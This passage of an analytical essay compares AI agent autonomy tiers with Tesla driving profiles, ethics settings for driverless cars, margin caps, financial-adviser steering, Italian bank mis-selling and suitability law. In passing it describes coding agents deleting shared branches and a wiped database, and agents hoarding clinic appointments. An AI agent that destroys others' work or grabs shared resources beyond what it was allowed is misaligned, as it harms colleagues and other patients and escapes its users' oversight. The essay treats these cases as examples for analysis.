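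The profile names were also misleading, since a driver who picked "Average" could reasonably have expected ordinary, lawful driving. The condition about pedestrians protected only the pedestrians the car detected. An agent that deletes shared branches after finding no recent activity has a similar weakness, because a branch can also look inactive when a colleague is on a month's leave.

NHTSA has responded less decisively to a later profile. In October 2025, Tesla introduced "Mad Max", which it said offered "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than its Hurry profile (Engadget, *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode*). Some drivers said on social media that cars using it could exceed the speed limit. NHTSA said it was seeking information from Tesla and that "the human behind the wheel is fully responsible" for obeying traffic laws (Claims Journal, 2025).

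Earlier that month, NHTSA had opened a broader investigation into traffic violations by cars using FSD, which covers about 2.9 million vehicles. In December it sent Tesla detailed questions in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), citing 62 complaints. The violations it lists include running red lights and entering opposing lanes, but not speeding, and the letter doesn't mention Mad Max. NHTSA asked for 33 details about each incident, including the map version but not the driver's chosen profile, so Tesla's answers may not show whether the bolder profiles lead to more violations.

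NHTSA gave Tesla until February 2026 to answer one of the questions, and Electrek described the investigation as still running that spring. NHTSA doesn't appear to have announced any finding about Mad Max. In August, Tesla still offered five profiles, from "Sloth" to "Mad Max", according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (2026). Tesla's head of AI indicated that the company had no plans to bring back an older setting that let drivers set a maximum speed. Some owners complained that the "Standard" profile was too fast, and others that Mad Max sometimes drove below the limit. The profiles' behaviour could change with each software update, but the driver still had to pay any speeding ticket.

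Holding the driver responsible gives her a reason to choose carefully, but it doesn't protect a pedestrian if she chooses badly. It doesn't work at all when there is no driver. *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in October 2026, NHTSA began considering a petition that accuses Tesla's driverless taxis of speeding in active school zones. The evidence so far is only three videos and four incidents with no crashes, and NHTSA has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to investigate.

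### Should passengers choose whom a car protects?

Philosophers and lawyers have debated a more extreme version of this choice. If a driverless car can't avoid a crash, it may have to put either its passenger or a pedestrian at risk. In *The Ethical Knob*, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) explore letting the passenger decide in advance, using a control with altruistic, impartial and egoistic settings.

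In a more precise version, the passenger gives her own life a weight w between 0 and 1, and the pedestrian's life gets the rest:

weighted harm of swerving = w × chance that the passenger dies

weighted harm of continuing = (1 − w) × chance that the pedestrian dies

The car does whichever has the smaller weighted harm. The table combines examples from the paper with an impartial setting for comparison.

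| Weight on the passenger's life | Chance that she dies if the car swerves | Chance that the pedestrian dies if it continues | Weighted harms (swerving, continuing) | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 70% | 0.25, 0.35 | Swerves |
| 0.6 | 50% | 70% | 0.30, 0.28 | Continues |
| 0.95 | 10% | 100% | 0.095, 0.05 | Continues |
| 0.99 | 2% | 100% | 0.0198, 0.01 | Continues |

In the last row, the car kills a pedestrian to spare its passenger a 2% risk. Contissa and colleagues doubt that the law should excuse such extreme settings. They say each legal system would have to set a threshold for "acceptable selfishness", and that passengers who choose selfish settings should pay more for insurance.

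They still see advantages in letting the passenger choose. The law often excuses someone who harms another person to save her own life, but it might not excuse a programmer who made the same choice while in no danger. If carmakers decided, they would be under pressure to favour passengers, who are their customers. And if the law required every car to be impartial, many people might refuse to use one, even if driverless cars were safer overall.

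The argument about necessity hardly applies to an agent, since a user's life doesn't depend on deleting a colleague's branch. But a tier can contain the same kind of weighting without anyone stating it. If a user weights her own losses at 0.95 and her colleagues' at 0.05, she treats $1 of her own losses as equal to $19 of theirs. She would accept up to $190 of expected damage to their work to save $10 of her own time.

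Gogoll and Müller instead favour a mandatory setting that minimises the risk of harm to everyone on the road. They argue that drivers who choose for themselves will each favour their own safety, leaving everyone worse off. Surveys from 2015 that Contissa and colleagues cite suggest the problem is real. People approved of cars that minimise deaths but preferred to ride in cars that protect their passengers. Most also seemed to oppose a law imposing the impartial setting. *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* argues that cars should have no ethics settings at all, whether chosen by the user or mandatory.

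The first two positions differ less than they seem to, because a knob with a legal threshold is a mandatory limit that leaves some choice within it. How much choice to leave depends largely on how often what benefits one person harms another.

### Two agents after the same appointment

Suppose two users, Mia and Ravi, each want an early appointment at a busy clinic. On the cautious tier, an agent books one slot. On the aggressive tier, it books every slot that might suit its user and cancels the extras later. The table uses invented numbers to show how good the result is for each of them.

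| | Ravi's agent is cautious | Ravi's agent is aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Mia's agent is cautious | Mia 3, Ravi 3 | Mia 1, Ravi 4 |
| Mia's agent is aggressive | Mia 4, Ravi 1 | Mia 2, Ravi 2 |

If Ravi's agent is cautious, Mia gets 4 from the aggressive tier and 3 from the cautious one. If his agent is aggressive, she gets 2 from the aggressive tier and 1 from the cautious one. She therefore gains 1 by choosing the aggressive tier whatever he does, but doing so lowers his payoff by 2. Ravi faces the same choice. If each chooses the tier that pays them more, they get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had chosen the cautious tier. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Gogoll and Müller see the same structure in personal ethics settings.

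Better questionnaires wouldn't help here, because the aggressive tier is better for Mia in every case and she should choose it even if she hates risk. Full disclosure would only make the advantage clearer to her, and a cautious default would last only until she noticed what other people's agents were doing. Two friends could agree to hold back, but thousands of strangers couldn't rely on such an agreement because they can't check one another's settings.

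A rule against holding several slots would give them 3 each. A charge for the aggressive tier could also work. If the charge were equivalent to 1.5, Mia would get 2.5 from the aggressive tier when Ravi's agent was cautious and 0.5 when his agent was aggressive, so she would do better with the cautious tier in both cases. Higher insurance premiums for selfish car settings would have a similar effect. But people who could easily afford the charge might pay it and keep taking the slots, and patients who book by phone, who are not included in the table, would lose out.

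Providers face the same problem as their users, because a provider that bans multiple bookings on its own may lose customers to one that allows them. The clinic can avoid this by accepting only one booking per patient, a rule that applies to every agent regardless of provider.

### What uniform limits cost

Much of an agent's work puts nobody else at risk. If Mia's agent renames her holiday photos, Ravi is no worse off. Suppose that for such a task the aggressive tier is worth 4 to its user and the cautious tier 3, whatever anyone else does. If everyone chooses freely, they can get 4 each. A rule that forces them onto the cautious tier would leave each of them with 3 and protect nobody. The prisoner's dilemma therefore supports limits on particular actions, but not a cautious tier for everything.

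Even a limit that protects other people can do harm if it drives users away. *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, which analyses surveys in the UK and Japan, reports that imposing any single ethics setting reduced the number of British respondents willing to buy a driverless car by 20%. The most respondents were willing to buy one when they could choose among three settings. The purchase was hypothetical, so the real effect might be smaller.

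Suppose 100 people would buy driverless cars if they could choose the setting. Each driverless car does 5 units of expected harm to other people, and each human-driven car does 10. A mandatory setting reduces the harm from each driverless car to 4.5, but 20 of the 100 people keep driving themselves, so total expected harm rises from 500 units to 560.

| | Harm from driverless cars | Harm from human drivers | Total |
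|---|---|---|---|
| Personal settings | 100 × 5 = 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Mandatory setting | 80 × 4.5 = 360 | 20 × 10 = 200 | 560 |

The mandatory setting makes every driverless car safer, but total harm rises by 12%. It would have to reduce the harm from each driverless car by a quarter to keep total harm from rising.

The effect of limiting an agent depends on what users who reject it do instead. Someone who gives up an agent because it won't delete shared branches may delete them by hand, probably after a closer look, or may switch to an agent with no limits. Narrow limits make both less likely. An agent that won't delete colleagues' work should also put off fewer people than a car that might sacrifice its owner.

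### A cap that no customer can waive

Finance also has rules to protect people other than the customer, and they work differently from suitability rules. A US investor can buy shares on margin, meaning partly with money borrowed from her broker. Under the Federal Reserve's Regulation T, she must generally pay at least half the price herself. She can't waive this by showing that she is an aggressive investor or by signing a form. Some large accounts qualify for a limit based on the risk of the whole portfolio instead, but those customers can't set their own limit either.

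Suppose she has $10,000. With the cap, she can borrow another $10,000 and buy shares worth $20,000. Selling the shares would repay the loan unless they had lost more than half their value. Without the cap, a broker might lend her $90,000, letting her buy shares worth $100,000. If the shares then fell by 30%, they would be worth $70,000, so she would have lost all her own money and still owe $20,000. If she couldn't pay, the broker would bear that loss. Brokers who see such losses coming sell their customers' shares, which can push prices down for investors who never borrowed.

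Forced selling of this kind worsened the crash of 1929, and in 1934 Congress gave the Federal Reserve the power to limit such borrowing. The law's main aim was to limit how much of the country's credit went into stock market speculation, and the House committee behind it described the protection of small speculators as a by-product.

Caps that mainly protect the customer are often easier to opt out of. The EU limits how much ordinary customers can borrow to trade contracts for difference, which are bets on price movements. For major currencies, a customer's position can be at most 30 times her own stake. But a sufficiently experienced or wealthy customer can ask the firm to treat her as a professional, which removes the cap.

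The same distinction makes sense for agents. A user should be able to override a limit that protects only her, but not one that protects her colleagues.

Regulation T also leaves customers free to choose which shares to buy and whether to borrow. Because it applies to every US broker, none can attract customers by offering to ignore it.

### Which actions to fix

For each action, a provider should ask who could lose if it goes wrong and whether they have agreed to the risk. If only the user could lose, her tier can set the limit, subject to the check on whether she can bear the loss. If others could lose something that matters and haven't agreed to the risk, the limit should be the same on every tier. The table applies this test to some familiar actions.

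| Action | Who else could lose | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming the user's photos | Nobody | The user, through her tier |
| Spending the user's own money | Usually nobody | The user, up to what she can afford to lose |
| Sending a routine reply | The recipient, slightly | The user, through her tier |
| Deleting branches on a shared server | Colleagues | Fixed: only with the branch owner's agreement |
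| Sharing hotel guests' details | The guests | Fixed: only for the purposes for which they gave them |
| Booking clinic appointments | Other patients | Fixed: one slot at a time |

A fixed limit can still allow an action if the people it puts at risk agree. If the colleagues who own the old branches agree to have them deleted, the agent can delete them on any tier that would let it delete the user's own. In a company, the person in charge of the repository may be able to agree for everyone. Choosing the loosest tier doesn't count as that agreement.

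The agent often won't know who owns something on a shared system, so it should assume that somebody else does until it has evidence to the contrary. When the programmer asked the agent to clean up old branches, it could have deleted the local copies, if her tier allowed it. It could then have given her a list of the shared ones, with the name of the last person to work on each, so that she could ask her colleagues after lunch.

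Some current menus don't meet this standard. Bypass permissions in Claude Code and Full access in Codex can allow the deletion on the shared server. A team can protect itself by having the server refuse to delete important branches, whichever agent sends the command. But the guests in Omar's database have no similar way to protect themselves, so they depend on Omar and his agent's provider.

Providers also have to decide which harms are small enough to ignore. Every email takes a little of somebody's time, but an agent that needed each recipient's agreement could never write to anyone new. A reasonable starting point is to let the agent do what its user could lawfully and considerately do by hand. But an agent can do the same things far more often. Few employers would mind if a job seeker wrote to 20 of them in a week, but if her agent writes to 20,000, and other people's agents do the same,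 employers may stop reading applications. For actions like this, a fixed limit has to restrict the number of actions as well as the kind.

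## Guarding against providers who steer the choice

Fixed limits protect other people, but they leave the user to decide how much of her own time and property to put at risk. The provider decides which tiers to offer, sets the default, and may earn more if she chooses a looser tier. Financial advisers have been in a similar position for decades, and researchers have measured how much a client's portfolio depends on who advises her.

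### How much depends on the adviser

Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues (2017), in *Retail Financial Advice*, obtained records from four financial firms on more than 10,000 Canadian advisers and their 800,000 clients. The records included each client's risk tolerance, age, income, financial knowledge and investment horizon. The researchers used these traits to predict each client's risky share, the proportion of the portfolio invested in shares.

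The advisers did take some account of risk tolerance. The least tolerant clients had an average risky share of 40%, and the most tolerant 80%. But clients with similar traits often held very different portfolios, so the traits explained little of the overall variation:

| What the team used to predict the risky share | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| The client's traits | 12% |
| The adviser's identity | 22% |
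| Both | 30% |

The identity of a client's adviser therefore predicted her portfolio better than all the information on her form. It also better predicted her home bias, the share of her equity investments in Canadian funds. Clients' traits explained 4% of the variation in home bias, and advisers explained another 24%.

Moving a client from an adviser at the 25th percentile of risk-taking to one at the 75th raises the risky share by 20 percentage points. For someone with $100,000, that means another $20,000 in shares. In the working paper version, Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues (2014) calculated that a client's risk tolerance would have to rise by three levels, from "low to moderate" to "high", to have the same effect. Klement's figure of 13.1% for how much investors' traits explain matches this earlier version, so it isn't independent evidence.

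### When an adviser retires

These percentages alone don't prove that advisers influence their clients. Bold investors may look for bold advisers, so the adviser's identity may partly reflect client preferences that the forms missed.

Foerster and colleagues tested this explanation on clients whose adviser had died, retired or resigned. They left out clients who had chosen to switch advisers, since a change in preferences might have caused both the switch and the new portfolio. After the change of adviser, clients' portfolios shifted away from the mix common among the old adviser's clients and towards the mix common among the new adviser's. If portfolios reflected only what clients wanted, they should have stayed much the same.

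In the working paper, the team looked only at new investments, because early-sale charges can lock clients into old funds for up to seven years. They also replaced the traits on the form with the client's identity, which captures every lasting difference between clients, recorded or not. Client identity explained 31.3% of the variation in risky share, and adding the adviser's identity raised this to 47.5%. Clients had preferences of their own, but advisers mattered about as much. The test used only about 1,800 clients and 470 advisers, and some clients may have helped choose their new adviser.

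The adviser's identity also mattered about as much among advisers with varied clients as among those whose clients resembled one another. An adviser is unlikely to share the tastes of a whole varied group, so matching between like-minded people probably explains little of the effect.

### Self-interest and honest error

An adviser who gives every client a similar portfolio may want the commission or may sincerely think the portfolio is best. Foerster and colleagues could compare advisers' portfolios with their clients' because more than half of the advisers kept their own investments at the firm they worked for. After allowing for clients' traits, the strongest predictor of the risk an adviser's clients took was the share of his own portfolio in risky assets. Each extra 10 percentage points in his share went with an extra 2.5 points in theirs.

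This suggests sincerity, but sincerity doesn't easily explain another of their results. Advisers aged 60 or older put about 10 percentage points more of their clients' money into shares than the youngest advisers did, and the advisers' own portfolios don't account for the difference. Foerster and colleagues suggest this is because share funds pay higher commissions and advisers close to retirement worry less about their reputation.

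A United States experiment, reported in *The Market for Financial Advice* (Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar, 2012), found stronger signs of self-interest. Trained auditors posing as clients met advisers and presented different portfolios. Some portfolios had a fault that served the advisers' interests, such as chasing funds that had recently done well, while others ran against those interests, such as one made up of index funds with very low fees. The advisers failed to correct clients' mistakes and often reinforced those that benefited the advisers. They pushed actively managed funds with higher fees even when the client already had a well-diversified, low-fee portfolio.

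However, an adviser who honestly believed in active management would have recommended those funds too. To separate the two motives, *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) examined how Canadian advisers invested their own money. It used records on more than 4,000 advisers, including the personal investments of most of them. The advisers traded often, chased recent winners and bought expensive funds, much as their clients did. Their own funds charged 2.44% a year on average, compared with 2.35% for their clients' funds. Both groups earned about three percentage points a year less than comparable market benchmarks.

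These advisers kept buying bad funds after they left the industry, when they could no longer be doing it to persuade clients that the funds were good. In a draft of the same paper, Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2018) calculated that the average adviser would have earned more by copying his clients' portfolios.

Despite these results, conflicts of interest may still drive some advisers, and firms elsewhere may behave differently, as Linnainmaa and colleagues point out. A firm can also profit by hiring people who mistakenly but sincerely believe in expensive products. Such hiring doesn't explain the Canadian results, because those advisers were franchisees whom the firms barely screened, but an AI company could easily do something similar. A provider that promotes the designers who most want users to stop approving actions will get looser tiers without asking anyone to mislead a customer.

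The two motives also call for different remedies. Changing how an adviser is paid can reduce self-interest, but an adviser who invests his own money in the funds he recommends will keep recommending them until someone changes his mind.

### Making the profile fit the product

Some sellers choose the product first and then adjust the customer's profile to match it. Italy has official evidence of this, because several of its banks sold their own shares and bonds to ordinary customers before they failed. The state later set up a compensation fund for savers. Fondo Indennizzo Risparmiatori's *Linee guida per la tipizzazione delle violazioni massive*, the fund's guidelines on widespread misconduct, include these practices:

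- using profiling procedures designed to push customers into the higher categories
- raising a customer's profile at the time of a purchase or shortly before it, without another justification
- giving a customer a risk level or time horizon that doesn't fit her age or assets
- rating the bank's own securities as less risky than a similar product from another company.

The fund drew on court rulings, arbitration decisions and sanctions against banks. Its list shows that officials recognised these patterns, but not how often each occurred.

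One of the failed banks was Banca Popolare di Vicenza, which raised capital in 2013 and 2014 by selling its unlisted shares. The shares fell from €62.50 to €0.10 within a couple of years. Inspectors from the European Central Bank wrote that the bank had either failed to draw up complete risk profiles or altered them to its advantage, according to Blitz Quotidiano's *Popolare Vicenza rifilò titoli rischiosi a 58mila clienti ignari*. Italy's competition authority, AGCM, said the bank in practice made some mortgages and other loans conditional on buying its shares or convertible bonds. A customer who needs the mortgage can't easily object to what the bank writes in her risk profile.

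The most vivid examples come from press reports, not official findings, about another bank, Banca Etruria. The bank needed capital in 2013 and sold subordinated bonds, which repay their holders only after other creditors if the bank fails. Blitz Quotidiano's *Banca Etruria* describes a woman of nearly 90 who had left school after the third year of primary school. The questionnaire that allowed her to invest €40,000 in these bonds recorded that she had a secondary school diploma. A builder who had finished only middle school was also recorded as having a diploma, and a man who had never attended university was recorded as having a degree.

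A false form can later count against the customer. In Blitz Quotidiano's *Banca Etruria un direttore negli ospizi a vendere*, a branch manager says the bank's administrators noticed the doctored forms in 2015. He produced a letter telling a client that his portfolio was unsuitable "on the basis of the information you provided". If he is right, bank staff had invented the answers that the letter attributed to the client.

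Sellers can also leave the customer's risk profile unchanged and ask the customer to waive it. *Le azioni delle banche non quotate* (Cerniglia, 2015) describes how Italian banks sold large numbers of unlisted shares to savers with low or medium-low risk profiles. Before EU rules changed in 2007, the banks had these customers sign clauses acknowledging that the purchase was unsuitable. Many of the clauses were ineffective because they didn't properly explain why it was unsuitable.

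Each method leaves a different trace:

| Method | What the seller does | What may reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Coaching | Hints at the answer that unlocks the product | Many customers score just above the cut-off |
| Pre-filling | Completes the form and has the customer sign it | Other records contradict the answers |
| Revising | Raises the profile to fit a planned sale | The change comes just before the purchase |
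| Tilted scoring | Sets points or cut-offs that favour high categories | Too many realistic test customers land in those categories |
| Mass waivers | Has customers accept an unsuitable product | Thousands of files contain the same waiver |

An agent's provider could coach users through software, without a salesperson, like the British crypto firms that used forms to tell customers to change a figure outside the permitted range.

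### What a provider gains from a looser tier

Agent providers rarely draw up risk profiles, so they have little opportunity to falsify them. A provider that wants users on a looser tier can instead make it the default, give it an attractive name or keep suggesting it.

Anthropic has done some of this with Claude Code. It made auto mode the default, stopped charging for auto mode's checks on the affected plans, and invites some users of other modes to switch. Anthropic also supplies most of the evidence that auto mode is safer than manual approval.

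Anthropic's motive for the change is a matter of conjecture. Its test results are a plausible reason, and there is no public evidence that it was trying to raise its income. There is also no public evidence that any provider has repeated such invitations until users gave in, or paid staff according to how many users loosened their settings. OpenAI also profits from heavy use of its agents, but it steers new users towards its most cautious mode.

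Whether a looser tier earns the provider more depends on how users pay. Some pay for how much work the model does, while others pay a flat monthly fee with a cap on use. Suppose an agent works 40 hours a month on a cautious tier, because it often waits for approval, and 120 hours on a loose one. The other numbers in this example are also invented.

| How the user pays | Provider's monthly profit, cautious tier | Provider's monthly profit, loose tier |
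|---|---|---|
| By use, with a profit of $1 an hour | $40 | $120 |
| $100 flat fee, with computing costs of $0.50 an hour | $80 | $40 |

The provider gains $80 when the first user loosens her tier, but loses $40 when the second user does. If the second user then reaches her cap and upgrades to a $200 plan, the provider's profit from her rises to $140, $60 more than on the cautious tier. The price plan is therefore the first place to look for a conflict of interest. Even with a flat fee, a provider may favour loose tiers because an agent that finishes more work attracts more customers.

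### When steering may help the user

A provider might reply that accidents cost it money too, through refunds, bad publicity and lost customers. How well this protects users depends on how much of the loss the provider bears.

Suppose the extra work on the loose tier is worth $150 a month, after payment, to the user who pays by use. The tier also adds a 1 in 400 chance each month of a $100,000 loss, which averages $250 a month. If she bears the whole loss, she is $100 a month worse off on average. If the provider bears 5% of it, she is still $87.50 worse off, while the provider is $67.50 better off. The provider would have a financial reason to keep her on the cautious tier only if it bore more than 32% of the loss.

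Publicity from a spectacular accident can greatly raise the provider's share. Headlines about the PocketOS deletion named Claude, although a different company supplied the coding agent. But an invoice that an agent files in the wrong folder gets no publicity, and the user may never notice the mistake. A provider's self-interest therefore protects users better from a wiped database than from thousands of small mistakes.

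The provider may also know better than its users which tier is safer, because it can see how millions of sessions end, while each user sees only her own. In Anthropic's study, the automated check caught far more of the planted dangerous commands than people did. Moving a typical user to automatic review could both protect her and increase the provider's income, so profit alone doesn't make the advice bad.

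The Canadian advisers are a useful precedent because they seem to have steered clients towards higher expected returns. A registration requirement announced in 2000 reduced the number of households using an adviser by roughly 10% compared with Quebec, where it didn't apply. From this difference, Foerster and colleagues estimated that having an adviser raised the proportion of a household's portfolio in risky assets by 30 percentage points. If shares return six percentage points a year more than safe assets, this shift adds 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 points a year to the household's expected return.

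But clients also paid about 1.7 percentage points a year more than they would have for a life-cycle fund, which adjusts its mix of investments automatically as retirement approaches. The published version of the study puts the extra cost at 1.5 points. By either estimate, fees offset most of the gain. Advisers may have helped in other ways, such as with taxes or by calming anxious clients, but good advice about risk can still cost more than it is worth.

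An agent's user could be in the same position if a looser tier saved her ten hours a month but doubled her bill. A provider that recommends a looser tier should therefore show her the likely change in cost and the rate of mistakes. It should be just as ready to recommend a tighter tier when its records suggest that one would suit her better. If it knows that a user on the loosest tier has no backups and says nothing, it can't credibly claim that its greater knowledge justifies inviting other users to move to looser tiers.

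### What an auditor would look for

An auditor could begin by repeating the Canadian calculation with agents. She would predict each user's tier from what the user wants and can afford to lose, then check how much the prediction improves when she adds the provider's name. Because tier names differ, she would need a common measure, such as the share of irreversible actions that the agent can take without asking. An invented result might look like this:

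| Users who let the agent take most irreversible actions without asking | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| Users with tested backups | 82% | 24% |
| Users without backups | 78% | 18% |

Backups change the figure by four to six percentage points, while the provider changes it by about 60. Tiers that cluster this strongly by provider are a warning sign, but they don't prove improper steering, because Provider A's agent may be safer or cautious people may prefer Provider B.

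To test the second explanation, the auditor could follow employees whose company replaces A's agent with B's. Like the clients whose adviser retired, these employees didn't ask to move. If most of them used a loose tier with A and a cautious one with B a few months later, while doing the same job, their own preferences are unlikely to explain the change. The auditor would also have to check that the company hadn't chosen both settings for them.

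If a provider uses a questionnaire, the auditor can run its scoring rules on simulated users. Consob, Italy's financial markets regulator, did this with financial firms in a study published as a discussion paper (Adria, Linciano and Quaranta, 2022). *Profilazione della clientela* (Quaranta and Soccorso, 2023) reports that the study examined how each firm scored and combined answers, then reproduced the firm's rules on a simulated sample.

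Such a simulation can show how much a provider's choice of cut-offs affects customers' ratings. Anna and Dev's firm asked five questions worth 1 to 5 points each, and rated customers conservative if they scored 11 or less and aggressive if they scored 19 or more. If every set of answers is equally likely, 14% of customers are conservative and 14% are aggressive. If the firm lowers both cut-offs by two points, the same answers make only 4% conservative and 32% aggressive. Real customers don't answer at random, so the auditor would use a realistic sample. She would also ask the provider to justify its cut-offs with evidence about how each tier performs, since an even split isn't necessarily the right one.

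The Italian guidelines suggest checking dates as well. The auditor could count how many users changed their answers within an hour of unlocking a looser tier, and how many of those changes were towards more risk. Some users change their answers without encouragement, like the options trader who claimed more experience after two rejections, so the auditor also needs to know what message the provider showed them just before the change.

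She could also open test accounts, much as Mullainathan and colleagues sent auditors to advisers. The first test user would have a cautious tier and no backups, the second the same tier and excellent backups, and the third the loosest tier and no backups. A provider that considered users' needs might invite the second to loosen her tier and urge the third to tighten hers. If it invited the first two to loosen theirs equally often and never contacted the third, its invitations would not depend on how well users could recover from an agent's mistakes.

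It is harder to tell whether a seller recommends a product for the income or because it believes the product is suitable. An auditor can look for a time when the seller's income changes but its knowledge of the product doesn't. *The Effect of Advisors' Incentives* studies such a change at a financial firm. Until 2018, the share of fees that advisers received varied between advisers and between funds, and then the firm made the shares equal. If an AI provider moves customers from a flat fee to payment by use, the auditor can check whether it starts inviting them to loosen their tiers more often soon afterwards. A new model released in the same week would spoil the comparison, because the provider might then have a good reason to recommend more autonomy.

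The auditor may be able to answer the question sooner from internal records. The Italian guidelines also list incentive policies that work against customers' interests, so she should ask whether any manager has a target for the number of users on a loose tier. She should also ask which tier the provider's own engineers use. If they use the one they recommend, they probably believe in it, but she still has to compare their computers with those of their customers. An engineer with hourly backups and a separate test system could sincerely recommend a tier that would make Omar lose a week of bookings.

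## How regulators enforce suitability

An auditor comparing users' profiles with their tiers needs the provider's records and someone with the power to act on her findings. Financial regulators have both the records and the power to act, because the law requires firms to match their recommendations to their customers and keep records of how they did so, and regulators can fine firms that fail.

### What an adviser owes a customer

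In the United States, the older rule is FINRA's *2111. Suitability*. It gives a broker who recommends an investment three duties:

- Reasonable basis. The broker must understand the product well enough to believe that it suits at least some investors.
- Customer-specific. The broker must have good grounds to believe that it suits this customer, given her age, finances, objectives, experience, time horizon, need for cash and risk tolerance.
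- Quantitative. A series of recommended trades must not be excessive when taken together, even if each trade would be acceptable alone.

A broker who recommends a bond he doesn't understand breaks the rule even if the bond happens to suit the customer. The quantitative duty is aimed at brokers who trade often to earn commission, and two ratios help to identify them:

turnover rate = purchases in a year ÷ average value of the account

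cost-equity ratio = trading costs in a year ÷ average value of the account

Suppose a customer's account is worth $50,000 on average. Over a year, her broker recommends purchases totalling $400,000, and the trading costs her $12,500. The turnover rate is 8 and the cost-equity ratio is 25%, so her investments must gain 25% for her to break even. The rule has no fixed limit, but US regulators commonly treat a turnover rate above 6 or a cost-equity ratio above 20% as a sign of excessive trading.

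A broker can't disclaim any of these duties, or recommend an investment without good grounds to believe the customer can afford it.

In June 2020, a stricter rule from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) replaced FINRA's for recommendations to households. *Regulation best interest* (eCFR) keeps the three duties and adds cost to what a broker must consider. It also forbids brokers to put their own interests ahead of the customer's. FINRA's rule now covers only recommendations outside the new regulation, such as those to companies.

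The regulation defines a conflict of interest as anything that might sway a broker "consciously or unconsciously". A firm must therefore address a commission that might influence its brokers even if they believe in the product, as many of the Canadian advisers seemed to. It can handle some conflicts by disclosing them, but it must reduce those that give an individual broker a reason to put himself first. It must also end sales contests, quotas and bonuses tied to selling particular securities within a limited period.

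The EU's equivalent is Article 25 of the MiFID II directive. Before a firm gives advice or manages a portfolio, it must collect much the same information about the client as the FCA requires in the UK. Before a trade it has advised, the firm must normally give the client a written statement of how the advice suits her. If it recommends replacing one investment with another, it must tell her whether the benefits exceed the costs.

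ESMA's guidelines, which set out how to write the questionnaires, also tell firms not to suggest that the client decides what is suitable, and not to ask her to confirm that an investment suits her. A signed agreement meant to limit the firm's responsibility doesn't comply with the law. If a firm chooses a more expensive or complicated product over an equivalent one, it should be able to justify the choice. The guidelines aren't binding law, but national regulators must tell ESMA whether they follow them and explain why if they don't.

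The UK inherited much of its suitability regime from the EU. The FCA's suitability rules are in chapters 9 and 9A of its conduct of business sourcebook (COBS). A provision titled *Assessment of suitability and appropriateness*, which the UK copied from EU law, forbids firms from creating confusion about who is responsible for the assessment. The firm remains responsible when software gives the advice.

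Since July 2023, British firms have also had to follow the Consumer Duty, which requires them to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. They must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm and help customers pursue their financial objectives. These obligations apply not only to advice but also to how firms design, price and explain their products.

### Trades that nobody recommended

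A customer who picks her own investments gets much less protection. In the US, both FINRA's rule and Regulation Best Interest apply only when a broker makes a recommendation. FINRA doesn't define "recommendation" and says that whether something counts as one depends on the facts and circumstances.

FINRA lists some material that doesn't count as a recommendation. A broker can use its website to assess a customer's risk profile and show her a model portfolio of 60% shares and 40% bonds without taking on the suitability duty, provided it discloses the model's assumptions, doesn't recommend a particular security, and meets other conditions. But telling a customer to keep the shares she already has counts as a recommendation, even though no trade follows.

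The EU has an intermediate category for customers who buy without advice. ESMA's *MiFID II supervisory briefing on appropriateness* (2019) explains that the firm's obligations depend on the service, the client and whether the product is complex.

| How the client invests | What the firm must check | What happens if the product doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| On the firm's advice, or through a portfolio it manages | Knowledge, experience, finances, objectives and risk tolerance | The firm must not recommend it or buy it for her |
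| Without advice, in a complex product | Knowledge and experience | The firm warns her, and she can go ahead |
| Without advice and on her own initiative, in a simple product | Nothing | The firm has told her beforehand that it won't check |

The law counts a product as simple if it is easy to understand, even if it is risky. Shares in a listed company count as simple, so the retired teacher could put all her rent money into one company without the firm asking her any questions. If she refuses to answer questions about a complex product, the firm warns her that it can't tell whether the product is appropriate, but she can still buy it.

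These boundaries give firms a reason to avoid giving advice. A firm that offers a list of funds and a search box has far less to assess, document and defend than one that tells the teacher which fund to buy. In the UK, the Consumer Duty narrows this gap because it also applies to firms that give no advice, but it doesn't require them to check whether each purchase suits the buyer.

### Proving that advice was unsuitable

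Suppose an adviser did put the teacher's savings into a volatile share fund. With some invented numbers, a regulator's case might rest on the following evidence:

- The customer record. Her form shows savings of $200,000, rent of $12,000 a year and no other money to pay it with.
- The product's risk. The fund lost 40% in its worst year.
- The mismatch. Another such year would leave her with $120,000, which covers ten years of rent instead of nearly 17.
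- The firm's supervision. A manager approved the sale without comparing the form with the fund, and did the same for 300 other customers.

The evidence about supervision allows the regulator to hold the firm responsible for all 301 sales, when it might otherwise have a case against only one adviser.

Under Regulation Best Interest, a broker's duty applies "at the time the recommendation is made", so the regulator doesn't have to show that the client lost money. An adviser who gambles with a cautious client's savings, as the adviser does in Clatterbuck and colleagues' story, breaches this duty even if the gamble pays off. A fall in the client's investments doesn't necessarily mean the advice was bad.

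Redress does depend on the result. In the UK, it usually aims to put the customer where she would be if she had received suitable advice:

redress = what a suitable investment would now be worth − what her investment is now worth

If a customer put £100,000 into an unsuitable fund that is now worth £70,000, and a suitable one would have grown to £106,000, the firm owes her £36,000. If the fund has instead grown to £115,000, the firm owes her nothing, although it still broke the rules.

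ESMA's *MiFID II supervisory briefing on suitability* (2019) states that supervisors will usually have to judge a firm's arrangements case by case. ESMA's *Final Report* (2022) on its guidelines therefore adds a list of good and poor practices that supervisors have seen. The amount of evidence also varies, because FINRA lets firms take a risk-based approach to documentation, so a firm can keep a shorter record for a simple fund than for a complex product.

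Regulators can't read every file, so they take samples. If 5% of a firm's sales are unsuitable, a random sample of 20 files has a 64% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 60 has a 95% chance. A few dozen files are therefore enough to reveal a widespread problem, but a handful of bad sales among thousands will probably go undetected.

### Six cases

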